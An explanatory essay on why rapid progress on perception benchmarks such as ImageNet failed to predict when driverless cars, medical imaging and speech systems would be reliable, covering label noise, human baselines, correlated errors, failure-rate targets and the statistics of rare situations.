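# Why progress on perception benchmarks failed to predict when AI systems would be reliable in use

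## What perception benchmarks measure and what was inferred from them

Perception, in AI research, means turning raw sensory input into a description, such as naming the object in a photograph, finding the pedestrians in a camera frame, or writing down the words in a recording. Researchers track progress on these tasks by measuring systems' average error on perception benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled images, sensor recordings or audio. Scores on several well-known benchmarks improved very fast during the 2010s, and by the middle of the decade research groups were announcing results that matched or beat those of people. Many observers concluded that driverless cars, automated radiology and dependable speech interfaces were a few years away. Dependable products mostly arrived later than that, and in narrower forms.

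### How a benchmark works

The best-known perception benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted by the nouns they illustrate. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that ImageNet's makers ran on part of the collection from 2010. The 2012 edition had 1,000 classes, from cowboy boots to more than a hundred breeds of dog, and each photograph had a single label. Teams trained their systems on roughly 1.28 million photographs and checked their progress on another 50,000, the validation set. For the test set, they received 100,000 photographs without labels, submitted their systems' guesses, and learned their scores when the competition closed. Withholding the labels matters because a system can memorise the photographs it was trained on, and a good score on those would not show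 how well it classifies new ones.

The main score was top-5 error. For each picture, a system names five classes, and the answer counts as wrong only if none of them matches the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because many photographs show several things while the label names just one. Top-1 error, the stricter measure, allows one guess. The score is the share of pictures the system gets wrong, so every error counts equally, whether the system confuses two breeds of terrier or fails to see a traffic light.

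The winning entry had a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto reduced the error to 16.4% with a deep neural network, a program that learns visual features from examples through many layers of simple units. Nearly everyone switched to this approach, and the winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, when Google won with a network named GoogLeNet. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) reports 2.99% for the 2016 winner and 2.25% for the 2017 winner, which was the paper's own entry. The error therefore fell about twelvefold in seven years, an average reduction of about 30% a year.

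Other fields use the same format. For driving, KITTI holds camera and laser recordings made from a car in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. nuScenes covers streets in Boston and Singapore and adds radar. Waymo Open comes from the test cars of the driverless-car company Waymo, which released it in 2019. In medicine, the chest X-ray datasets ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each pair more than a hundred thousand images with findings that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. For speech, Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Researchers score systems on it by word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

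### Where the human score came from

A claim of human parity means that a system's error rate on a benchmark equals the rate measured for people on the same material. The widely quoted human error rate for ImageNet, 5.1%, came from one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture beside a list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs for each class, and asked the user to pick five classes. Their first annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute, though some dogs and birds took several minutes each. He got 5.1% wrong. In 2014, GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong, a statistically significant difference. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had not thought of the right class.

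In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al.) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and claimed in its subtitle to surpass human-level performance. The human error rate was 5.1%, measured on one annotator's answers for 1,500 pictures, so the difference amounts to two or three pictures in 1,500. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which here is about 0.6 percentage points. The annotator's true error rate could therefore easily lie anywhere between 4% and 6%.

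The first human annotator tested by Russakovsky and colleagues had a similar average error rate to GoogLeNet but made different mistakes. They both misclassified the same picture in only 30 of 1,500 cases. Confusing similar breeds or species accounted for 37% of the human's errors and 7% of the network's. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, accounted for about a fifth of the network's errors and none of the human's. The network also had trouble with filtered photos, sketches, statues and plush toys.

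Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the classes, consulted a dog-show judge, and changed the scoring to accept any correct label for a picture. The best person scored 97.3% and the best model 95.5%, with overlapping margins of error. All five people scored 3 to 9 points above the level models had reached in early 2015. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which exclude dog breeds, the best person scored above 99% and the best network 95%. Memory of the test pictures can't explain the result. All five people were co-authors and three had reviewed the pictures months before, but the top scorer was one of the two who had never seen them.

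The date on which machines "reached human level" on ImageNet thus depends on which human they are compared with. The 2013 winner already had a lower error rate than the hastily trained annotator's 12.0%. The date is 2015 if the comparison is with Karpathy's 5.1%, and about 2020 if it is with the best of Shankar's five. An ordinary person, who doesn't know the 1,000 classes, would do much worse than any of them.

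### Saturation and wrong labels

By 2017 the errors were small enough for another problem, saturation, to appear. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the ceiling, or to the limit set by noise in the labels, that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the error expected from a test set of that size. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the top five systems are indistinguishable and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. They use "stagnation" for equal scores far below the ceiling, since a better method may still break the tie. Their definition of saturation doesn't depend on reaching the human score, because systems can pass it and still differ measurably from one another.

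Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, and they mention ImageNet as a non-language benchmark on which most new models score near the ceiling. The exact share is uncertain, because more than half of the benchmarks changed saturation category when they varied the settings of their saturation index, though the ranking of benchmarks changed little.

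ImageNet's labels limit what the benchmark can measure. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked paid online workers whether each picture contained an object of that class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras et al., 2020) found that workers tended to accept any plausible label. For more than 70% of pictures, they accepted some other label at least half as often as the official one. A worker could confirm that a picture contained a desk without judging whether "desk" was the best description of it, so the search query largely determined the label.

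Roughly a tenth of ImageNet's labels are wrong, perhaps somewhat more, and there may be no exact number. Russakovsky and colleagues found about 5 wrong in their sample of 1,500 and put the precision of the labels at 99.7%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators recheck all 50,000 validation pictures and found about 12% wrong, including the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all pictures show things from more than one class. Part of the gap between 0.3% and 12% must come from definitions. The new annotators marked only what a person notices on first viewing, and they rewrote many class descriptions, so a label that a lenient worker would have accepted can now count as an error. An earlier relabelling gives a different figure. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two relabellings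 and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of pictures.

With that much noise in the labels, a high score can partly reflect agreement with wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues' counts give 4,150 wrong labels among the 48,114 pictures that have a valid class, so a system that never made a mistake could match at most 91.4% of the original labels. The best model they tested, EVA-02, matches 91.3%, even though it is wrong on about one picture in twelve when scored against the corrected labels. To score that high on the original labels, it must often give the same wrong answer as the label, and their figures imply that it does so on at least 1,300 pictures. A model trained on ImageNet's labels apparently learns the labellers' habits as well as how to recognize the objects.

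In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for ImageNet and scored the original labels against them, as they would a model's answers. Recent models had begun to score higher than the original labels, and gains in accuracy on the original labels had become a weaker predictor of gains on the new ones.

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) came close to concluding that the remaining errors were noise and the task was finished. Online workers saw the pictures that a strong network had got wrong, together with the network's guesses, and a guess counted as correct if four out of five workers agreed with it. The top-5 error fell from 6.4% to below 2%, and the paper called ImageNet "(almost) solved as far as accuracy is concerned". But Tsipras and colleagues found that people accept plausible suggestions, so this procedure overstates the network's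 accuracy, just as the original procedure overstated the accuracy of the labels.

Guo's count is the best support for the noise explanation. Of the pictures that all 66 of his standard classifiers get wrong, 61% have a wrong label, and only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object. But a mislabelled picture is likely to be marked wrong for every model, so bad labels make up a larger share of this set than of a particular system's mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan et al., 2022) reviewed the remaining mistakes of a few top models and found that nearly half were not mistakes, while 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. Real errors were still mixed in with bad labels, and the average score did not show how many there were of each.

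As of 2026, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues, and most researchers still compute it with the 2012 labels. The best specialised image classifiers score around 90%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2026, scores only 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new ones. Researchers have tried to replace ImageNet with harder tests made from pictures that current models get wrong, but this also selects pictures whose labels are wrong. In one such test, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers, by Guo's count.

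### From scores to dates

Few people in the 2010s followed these arguments about labels. A wider public saw charts of machine error falling below a line marked "human". In *The Business of Artificial Intelligence* (*Harvard Business Review*, July 2017), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee put ImageNet error at about 5%, "at or better than human-level performance", and described voice recognition as nearly equal to people even in noisy places. They wrote that once systems surpass people at a task, "they are much likelier to spread quickly". They added that the vision systems in self-driving cars, which used to misidentify a pedestrian as often as once in 30 frames, now erred less than once in 30 million, but they gave no source for that figure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) put human error at roughly 5%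 on both ImageNet and Switchboard. On Switchboard, the machine error rate had dropped from 8.5% to 5.5% within a year.

Forecasts with dates attached followed for cars, radiology and speech. People rarely wrote out the reasoning that leads from a score to a date, but it needs at least these premises:

1. A low average error means a reliable system.
2. The remaining errors will fall as fast as the earlier ones did.
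3. The test resembles use.
4. Recognition is most of the job.
5. A system that is good enough gets deployed.

All five assumptions were plausible at the time, and if they all hold, a system that matches people on the benchmark should become a dependable product within a few years.

In the first premise, reliability means how rarely, predictably and harmlessly a system fails over a stated amount of real use. The pedestrian figure shows why an average failure rate is not enough to measure it. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30 million frames in about 280 hours. Whether an average of one bad frame per 280 hours matters depends on whether bad frames come singly or in long runs, and on what the car does during them.

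Seven years of data supported the premise about speed. If error kept falling by 30% a year, the next tenfold cut would take six or seven years. But ImageNet couldn't have measured that cut, because it would take error from 2.25% to about 0.2%, which is below even the organisers' very low estimate of the share of wrong labels.

Whether a benchmark resembles use depends partly on where its images come from. ImageNet's came from Flickr and search engines, so most were pictures that someone had chosen to take and post. A car's camera records whatever is in front of it, and a hospital scanner records whoever is ill. Recognition is also only part of the work. A driver has to guess what a cyclist will do next, and a radiologist has to talk to surgeons. Regulators, insurers, hospital managers and customers all have a say in deployment, and they may want something other than a better error rate.

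How forecasters should correct their method depends on which premise failed. If only deployment lagged, the scores were a fair guide to the technology, and forecasters could add some years for institutional delays. If later errors take longer to eliminate than early ones, or if the tests were easier than real use, the scores were a misleading guide to the technology itself, and the same could happen with other kinds of AI. Each premise therefore needs its own test against what happened in self-driving, medical imaging and speech recognition.

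The claim that forecasters were wrong also needs testing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in the same article, warned that success on ImageNet does not always carry over to pictures taken "in the wild", and that machine learning rarely replaces a whole job. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson listed slow implementation among the possible reasons why productivity statistics did not yet show gains from AI. These writers were optimists, but between them they had already questioned three of the five premises. Informed people may have mostly hedged, and the confident dates may have come from a smaller group, some of whom had products to sell. Checking this would require a record of who predicted what, for which product, by what date and with how much confidence.

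## How reliability differs from average accuracy

The first premise, that a low average error means a reliable system, is flawed because failures are measured in different units on benchmarks and in use. A benchmark score is a failure rate per item, such as a picture or a video frame. Passengers care about failures per trip, while road statistics use failures per mile and aviation rules use failures per hour of flight. A rate that looks tiny per item can be very high per trip, mile or hour.

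### Converting failure rates

Failures per hour equal the failure rate per item times the number of items a system handles in an hour. For a vehicle, dividing that by the average speed gives failures per mile. For a task of *k* steps with failure probability *p* at each step, the expected number of failures is *kp*. If the steps fail independently, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time.

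Suppose a camera detector processes 10 frames a second and misses the car ahead in 1% of them. In an hour it processes 36,000 frames and misses the car in 360. That is 120 misses in a twenty-minute trip, or about 14 a mile at 25 miles an hour.

The same conversion works for human drivers. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) starts from German motorway statistics for 2019, which record 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 kilometres an hour, that is one such accident in about 130,000 hours of driving. The camera detector would process more than 4 billion frames in that time. If every missed frame caused a crash, the detector could miss only one of those frames to match the human rate.

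Fortunately, most missed frames cause nothing at all, either because the miss is brief or because the missed object poses no danger.

### Correlated errors

Driving software uses a tracker to carry each object forward from one frame to the next, so a car does not vanish from the software's map when the detector misses it once. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case with a stopped car ahead. Isolated misses are harmless in this case, but the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more in a row lead to a crash.

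If a system misses on 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses on ten given frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At 36,000 frames an hour, such a run would occur about once in 300 billion years.

Successive frames show almost the same scene, a tenth of a second apart, so whatever made the detector miss a car in one frame is usually still there in the next. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) compares two causes of error during a left turn across oncoming traffic. If rain or snow disturbs the measured position of an oncoming car, the errors in successive frames can be treated as independent. But an error caused by the way the car's surface reflects recurs in frame after frame, and the software may misjudge the car's speed and turn into its path.

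In a simple model, the detector still misses 1% of frames overall, but after any miss it has a 90% chance of missing the next frame too. The misses then come in runs that average ten frames, with about 36 runs an hour. About 14 of those runs last at least ten frames, and about 9 last at least fourteen, long enough to cause a crash if a stopped car were ahead. The average error is the same as before, but dangerous runs now occur every few minutes.

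In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. They replaced its perception part with a model of perception errors that randomly lost sight of the vehicle ahead. They could set the share of time the vehicle was lost separately from the average length of each gap, which could be up to ten seconds. Standard detection scores don't measure the length of these gaps, although the researchers point out that losing an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error.

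Even work on crash risk can overlook how errors are grouped in time. Oboril and colleagues built a model that estimates collisions from perception errors, but it treats every frame as a new situation. They acknowledge this weakness with an example. Over 1,000 frames, the error rate is 0.5 whether the system misses a car once for 500 frames or a hundred times for five frames each. At 10 frames a second, the single long miss leaves the car undetected for 50 seconds. A tracker that can bridge nine missed frames in a row could cover all of the short misses, provided they were spread out.

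### Severity

Two systems with equal accuracy can also differ in how bad their errors are. Oboril and colleagues separate errors that overstate the danger, such as a phantom obstacle, from errors that understate it, such as a missed car. A phantom obstacle makes the car brake unnecessarily, but on a motorway at 130 kilometres an hour, one that lasts a second can cause a severe collision only if another car is following less than 20 metres behind. If the system misses a car, it may not brake at all. Many misses are harmless, though. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the example of a missed object 50 metres off the side of the road, which would not have changed what the car did.

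A small test by Oboril and colleagues shows how loosely average error and danger are connected. They ran PointPillars, a laser-based detector that finds around 90% of objects, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. For each miss, they assumed the worst case, with the vehicle ahead standing still and the automated car driving at the speed limit. Even so, only three misses, 17 frames in all, could have led to severe or fatal injuries.

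Despite its 90% detection rate, the academic detector was far from safe. By one estimate, about a fifth of its severe misses would cause a crash, which works out to one severe crash every 25 minutes. Counting the 17 missed frames as three events would lengthen the interval to a little over two hours, but human drivers average 130,000 hours between severe crashes. To match them, a detector could make only about one severe miss every 20,000 hours. Commercial cars combine several kinds of sensor and should do far better than this detector, but the rates of severe misses and crashes cannot be calculated from a 90% detection rate.

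Oboril and colleagues assume that formal safety rules prevent planning errors, so only perception errors can cause a collision. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models both kinds of error. Perception failures are rare in its model, so most of the risk comes from hazards that the car detects correctly but handles badly. That result depends on the rates the modellers chose, and it doesn't settle which kind of error is worse in real cars. But a perception benchmark doesn't measure planning failures at all.

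### Required failure rates

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on failures that would do more harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a failure that causes passengers only discomfort about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for failures that cause distress and possibly injuries, once in 10 million for those that seriously injure or kill a few people, and once in a billion for those that kill many, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

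The last figure applies to each type of failure, though people often quote it as if it applied to a whole aircraft. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four aircraft accidents worldwide per million flight hours in the 1970s. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that was four per 10 million hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The FAA traces the next step to the certification of Concorde, when British regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them.

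Standards elsewhere use other units, which makes them hard to compare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which borrows from safety engineering to measure AI agents, cites a limit for the strictest level of industrial protection systems of about 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per occasion on which the protection has to act. For cars, Oboril and colleagues suggest a target 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, or 1 to 10 million hours between severe collisions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls for a thousandfold improvement, from a fatality rate of roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour of human driving to 10⁻⁹. The 10⁻⁹ figure comes partly from aviation, but it covers all fatal accidents together, so it is about a hundred times stricter than the 10⁻⁷ for an aircraft's systems.

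No one tests an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate failure rates as low as one per billion hours from the failure rates of its parts. If either of two independent units can do the job and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA treats any set of failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure, and it doesn't accept a design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. Perception systems have trouble meeting this condition. Fog degrades both cameras and laser scanners, and two neural networks trained on the same data may miss the same odd-looking vehicle. A developer who can't show independence can't multiply the parts' failure probabilities and has to measure the failure rate of the whole system.

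### How much a clean record proves

Measuring a very low failure rate takes a very long time. Suppose a system has probability *p* of failing each of *n* independent trials. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

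If nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but can't rule out a lower one.

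ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures. Even if all its labels were right, a perfect score would only show that the error rate is below 3/50,000, or 0.006%. At 10 frames a second, a rate just under that limit means about two errors an hour. The true rate could be much lower, but the test could not show it. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and video frames are far from independent. If the scene changes every ten seconds, an hour of driving is closer to 360 trials than to 36,000, and an hour without errors only shows that the detector fails in fewer than about 0.8% of scenes.

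In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is the failure rate per mile, the reliability *R* = 1 − *F* is the probability of driving a mile without a failure. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that reliability is at least *R* is *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln *R*. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than the 2013 rate (*C* = 0.95, *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) would therefore take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

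This minimum applies only if the cars kill nobody during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. For the comparison with human drivers, they required 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

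| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The blog Driverless Future objects that the RAND report counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes. One crash can kill several people, so there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths, and counting crashes makes the required distance slightly longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula.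 The larger estimates involve at least 40 deaths, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well.

### Whether other evidence comes sooner

Developers can judge safety sooner by counting injuries, which the table shows provide evidence about 70 times faster than deaths. Waymo's driverless fleet has driven well over 100 million miles and long ago passed the 3.9 million needed for evidence from injuries.

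Injury rates help predict death rates only if the two rise and fall together. Among human drivers there are about 71 reported injuries for every death. An automated car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still, very rarely, fail to detect a stationary truck while driving at full speed. If it had half the human injury rate but three times as many deaths per injury, its death rate would be 50% higher than that of human drivers. But a car with 80% fewer injuries would need five times as many deaths per injury just to match the human death rate. A drop in injuries is therefore decent evidence about deaths only if it is large.

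Near-misses are more frequent still. Kalra and Paddock describe how, after a safety driver takes over, developers work out what the car would have done without the intervention and whether it would have crashed. The answer depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. Estimating deaths from near-misses requires another ratio, deaths per near-miss, which nobody has measured for automated cars.

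Another reply is that no developer starts from ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of a follow-up to the RAND study, argues that the useful question is how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. If they are 90% sure that a car is as safe as a human driver, and think it is otherwise ten times as dangerous, about 24 million miles without a death would make them 99% sure. If the alternative is a car only twice as dangerous, they need 220 million miles, nearly the RAND figure. Prior confidence therefore helps engineers rule out a very dangerous car quickly, but helps much less with one that is moderately worse than human drivers. They also need evidence to justify the initial 90%.

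Simulation can supply part of the evidence for reliability. Salay and colleagues split the crash rate for each type of hazard into three factors: how often the situation arises, how often perception fails in it in the harmful way, and how often that failure ends in a crash. Suppose a situation arises once in 1,000 hours and perception fails harmfully in one case in 10,000. The rate of harmful failures is then 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would take 30 million failure-free hours on the road to show. Showing that perception fails in no more than one case in 10,000 takes only 30,000 failure-free trials of that situation, which a developer can collect or stage. This reduction in testing is the best answer to the RAND calculation.

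The simulator mostly supplies the third factor. Piazzoni and colleagues fed ready-made perception errors into their simulator because realistic sensor signals take too much computation to simulate in real time. A test like this shows what a car does after an error, but the frequency of errors still has to come from real recordings.

The method also covers only the hazards on the developer's list. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and light trucks. If the aim is one-hundredth of the human crash rate, the missing 0.6% would use up more than half of the allowed crashes. The list describes how people crash, so an automated car may crash in ways that are not on it.

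## Why rare situations take so long to cover

The second premise behind the forecasts was that the remaining errors would fall as fast as the earlier ones had. How fast they fall depends on how the errors are spread over situations. If a few common situations cause most failures, developers can collect examples of each and retrain the system. If the failures come from a hundred thousand situations that each turn up once in billions of miles, developers haven't seen most of them yet, and fixing the ones they have seen lowers the failure rate very little.

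### Heavy tails and long tails

Engineers use "long tail" loosely, for the many situations that are each rare but together make up a large share of what a system meets, or of its failures. In statistics, "heavy-tailed" and "long-tailed" are exact properties of a probability distribution. The distribution of a random quantity *X*, such as the size of an insurance claim, is heavy-tailed if the probability that *X* exceeds *x* falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that eᵗˣ · P(*X* > *x*) is unbounded for every positive *t*. The distribution is long-tailed if a value that exceeds a very high level almost certainly exceeds it by any fixed further amount, meaning that P(*X* > *x* + *t* | *X* > *x*) approaches 1 as *x* grows, for every positive *t*. Every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not long-tailed, but these are artificial, and the heavy-tailed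 distributions in common use have both properties.

We can apply this to driving by numbering situations from the most common to the rarest and letting *X* be the number of the next one a car meets. If each situation is half as common as the one before, *X* has a light tail, and the ten most common situations cover 99.9% of driving. Under a power law, the *k*-th most common situation has a probability proportional to *k*⁻ᵃ, with *a* above 1, and *X* has a heavy tail. Covering 99.9% of driving then takes about 600 situations if *a* is 2, and nearly 600,000 if *a* is 1.5.

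The size of the losses can also have a heavy tail, which is a separate problem. *What's hard about long tails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with a fire insurer whose possible claims are so large that its expected loss is infinite. Readers objected that real payouts are capped. The author agreed, and replied that the trouble usually comes from many unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. The difficulty in driving comes mostly from events like these.

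### Missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet seen in the data. Estimating it from past frequencies always gives zero, because every unseen kind has a count of zero. I. J. Good and Alan Turing proposed a better estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) analyses the Good–Turing estimate in detail.

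Suppose a test car records 20 obstacles in the road: eight traffic cones, four cardboard boxes, three dogs, two tyres, a mattress, a ladder and a goat. Three kinds appear only once, so the estimated probability that the next obstacle is of a new kind is 3/20, or 15%. This works because, if we compare each record with the other 19, only the mattress, the ladder and the goat have no match, so three of the 20 would have been new.

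With 20 records the estimate is rough, but it becomes accurate in large samples if the distribution is heavy-tailed, so a developer facing a heavy tail can at least estimate how much is still missing. For light tails, such as in the halving example above, the missing mass can vary widely around its average, and the estimate may be far off relative to the true value. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no estimator is accurate in relative terms for every distribution.

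The same records can also be used to estimate the shape of the tail. Under a power law, the fraction of observed kinds that have been seen only once approaches 1/*a* as the data grow. In the example that fraction is 3/7, which would put *a* at about 2.3.

### How slowly the missing mass falls

Suppose the *k*-th most common situation has probability *ck*⁻ᵃ, where the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. After *n* observations, a given situation has almost certainly appeared if its probability is well above 1/*n*, and almost certainly hasn't if its probability is well below that. The boundary is at the rank *K* where *cK*⁻ᵃ = 1/*n*. Therefore *K*ᵃ = *cn*, and *K* grows as *n* to the power 1/*a*.

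The missing mass is roughly the total probability of all ranks beyond *K*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives *cK*¹⁻ᵃ/(*a* − 1), which equals *K*/((*a* − 1)*n*). Since *K* grows as *n* to the power 1/*a*, the missing mass falls as *n*⁻ᵇ, where *b* = 1 − 1/*a*.

Cutting the missing mass tenfold therefore takes 10 to the power 1/*b* times as much data. That is 100 times as much if *a* is 2, 1,000 times if *a* is 1.5, and a hundred billion times if *a* is 1.1. Even with the light, halving tail, the missing mass falls only about as fast as 1/*n*, so each additional nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in the failure rate) takes about ten times the data.

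Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) connects this result to machine learning. It models a learner that memorises the right answer for every kind of case it has seen and fails on all others, so its average error is the missing mass. Hutter compared the model's prediction with results from a word classification task on the first 20,469 words of a book. The error followed a power law at first, then departed from it because the frequencies of the rarest words did not fit the same pattern as the rest.

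Real systems usually need more than one example of each kind of situation. If they need ten, they need about ten times the data throughout, but the exponent stays the same.

### Koopman's argument about vehicle safety

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made the practical argument with two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles on average. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the first car has met every kind about ten times, and with luck its developers have fixed them all. The second car has met only 1% of its kinds, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

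Before the fixes, the two cars have the same failure rate and would look the same in safety statistics, but their failure logs would differ. Each log would hold about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every entry in the second car's log would be the only one of its kind, so the Good–Turing estimate of its missing mass would be about 99%.

Koopman's example contains no power law because every surprise on his list is equally frequent. The missing mass therefore falls exponentially with distance, and each tenfold cut takes the same number of additional miles, about 230 million for the first car and 230 billion for the second. So a finite list can be as impractical to cover as an infinite one.

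In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could prevent the process of driving, failing and fixing from working. Whether this happens on real roads depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how often each occurs. Koopman had no measurements of either, and he put a question mark in the title of his slide showing the heavy tail.

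Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that many rare situations are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough of these combinations. Koopman thinks that covering enough rare situations to drive without human help is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all.

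*What's hard about long tails* calculates that if a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. This counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, which is still far too many to fix one at a time. A commenter on the post made a better objection, that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. The failures of early self-driving cars looked more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Counting the kinds of failure that occur only once in a particular car's failure log could show how likely rare failures are for that car.

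### The curse of rarity

Koopman assumed that a developer who has seen a problem can fix it. Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that rare events are also hard to learn from after they are recorded. They say that the shape of the tail "is not essential" and that rarity itself is the problem.

Training a neural network changes its parameters in many small steps. For each step, the software estimates the best direction, the gradient, by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose that only one example in a million is safety-critical and that the others contribute nothing on average to learning safe behaviour. The others still add noise, and Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the estimated gradient is at least a million times what it would be if the software ignored them. In general, if the critical share is 10⁻ʳ, the variance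 is at least 10ʳ times as large.

One assumption is that gradients are as large on ordinary examples as on critical ones. Liu and Feng say this is approximately true at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. A network that already drives well on empty roads should get only small gradients from more examples of them, so the penalty is probably much smaller late in training, when the rare cases matter most.

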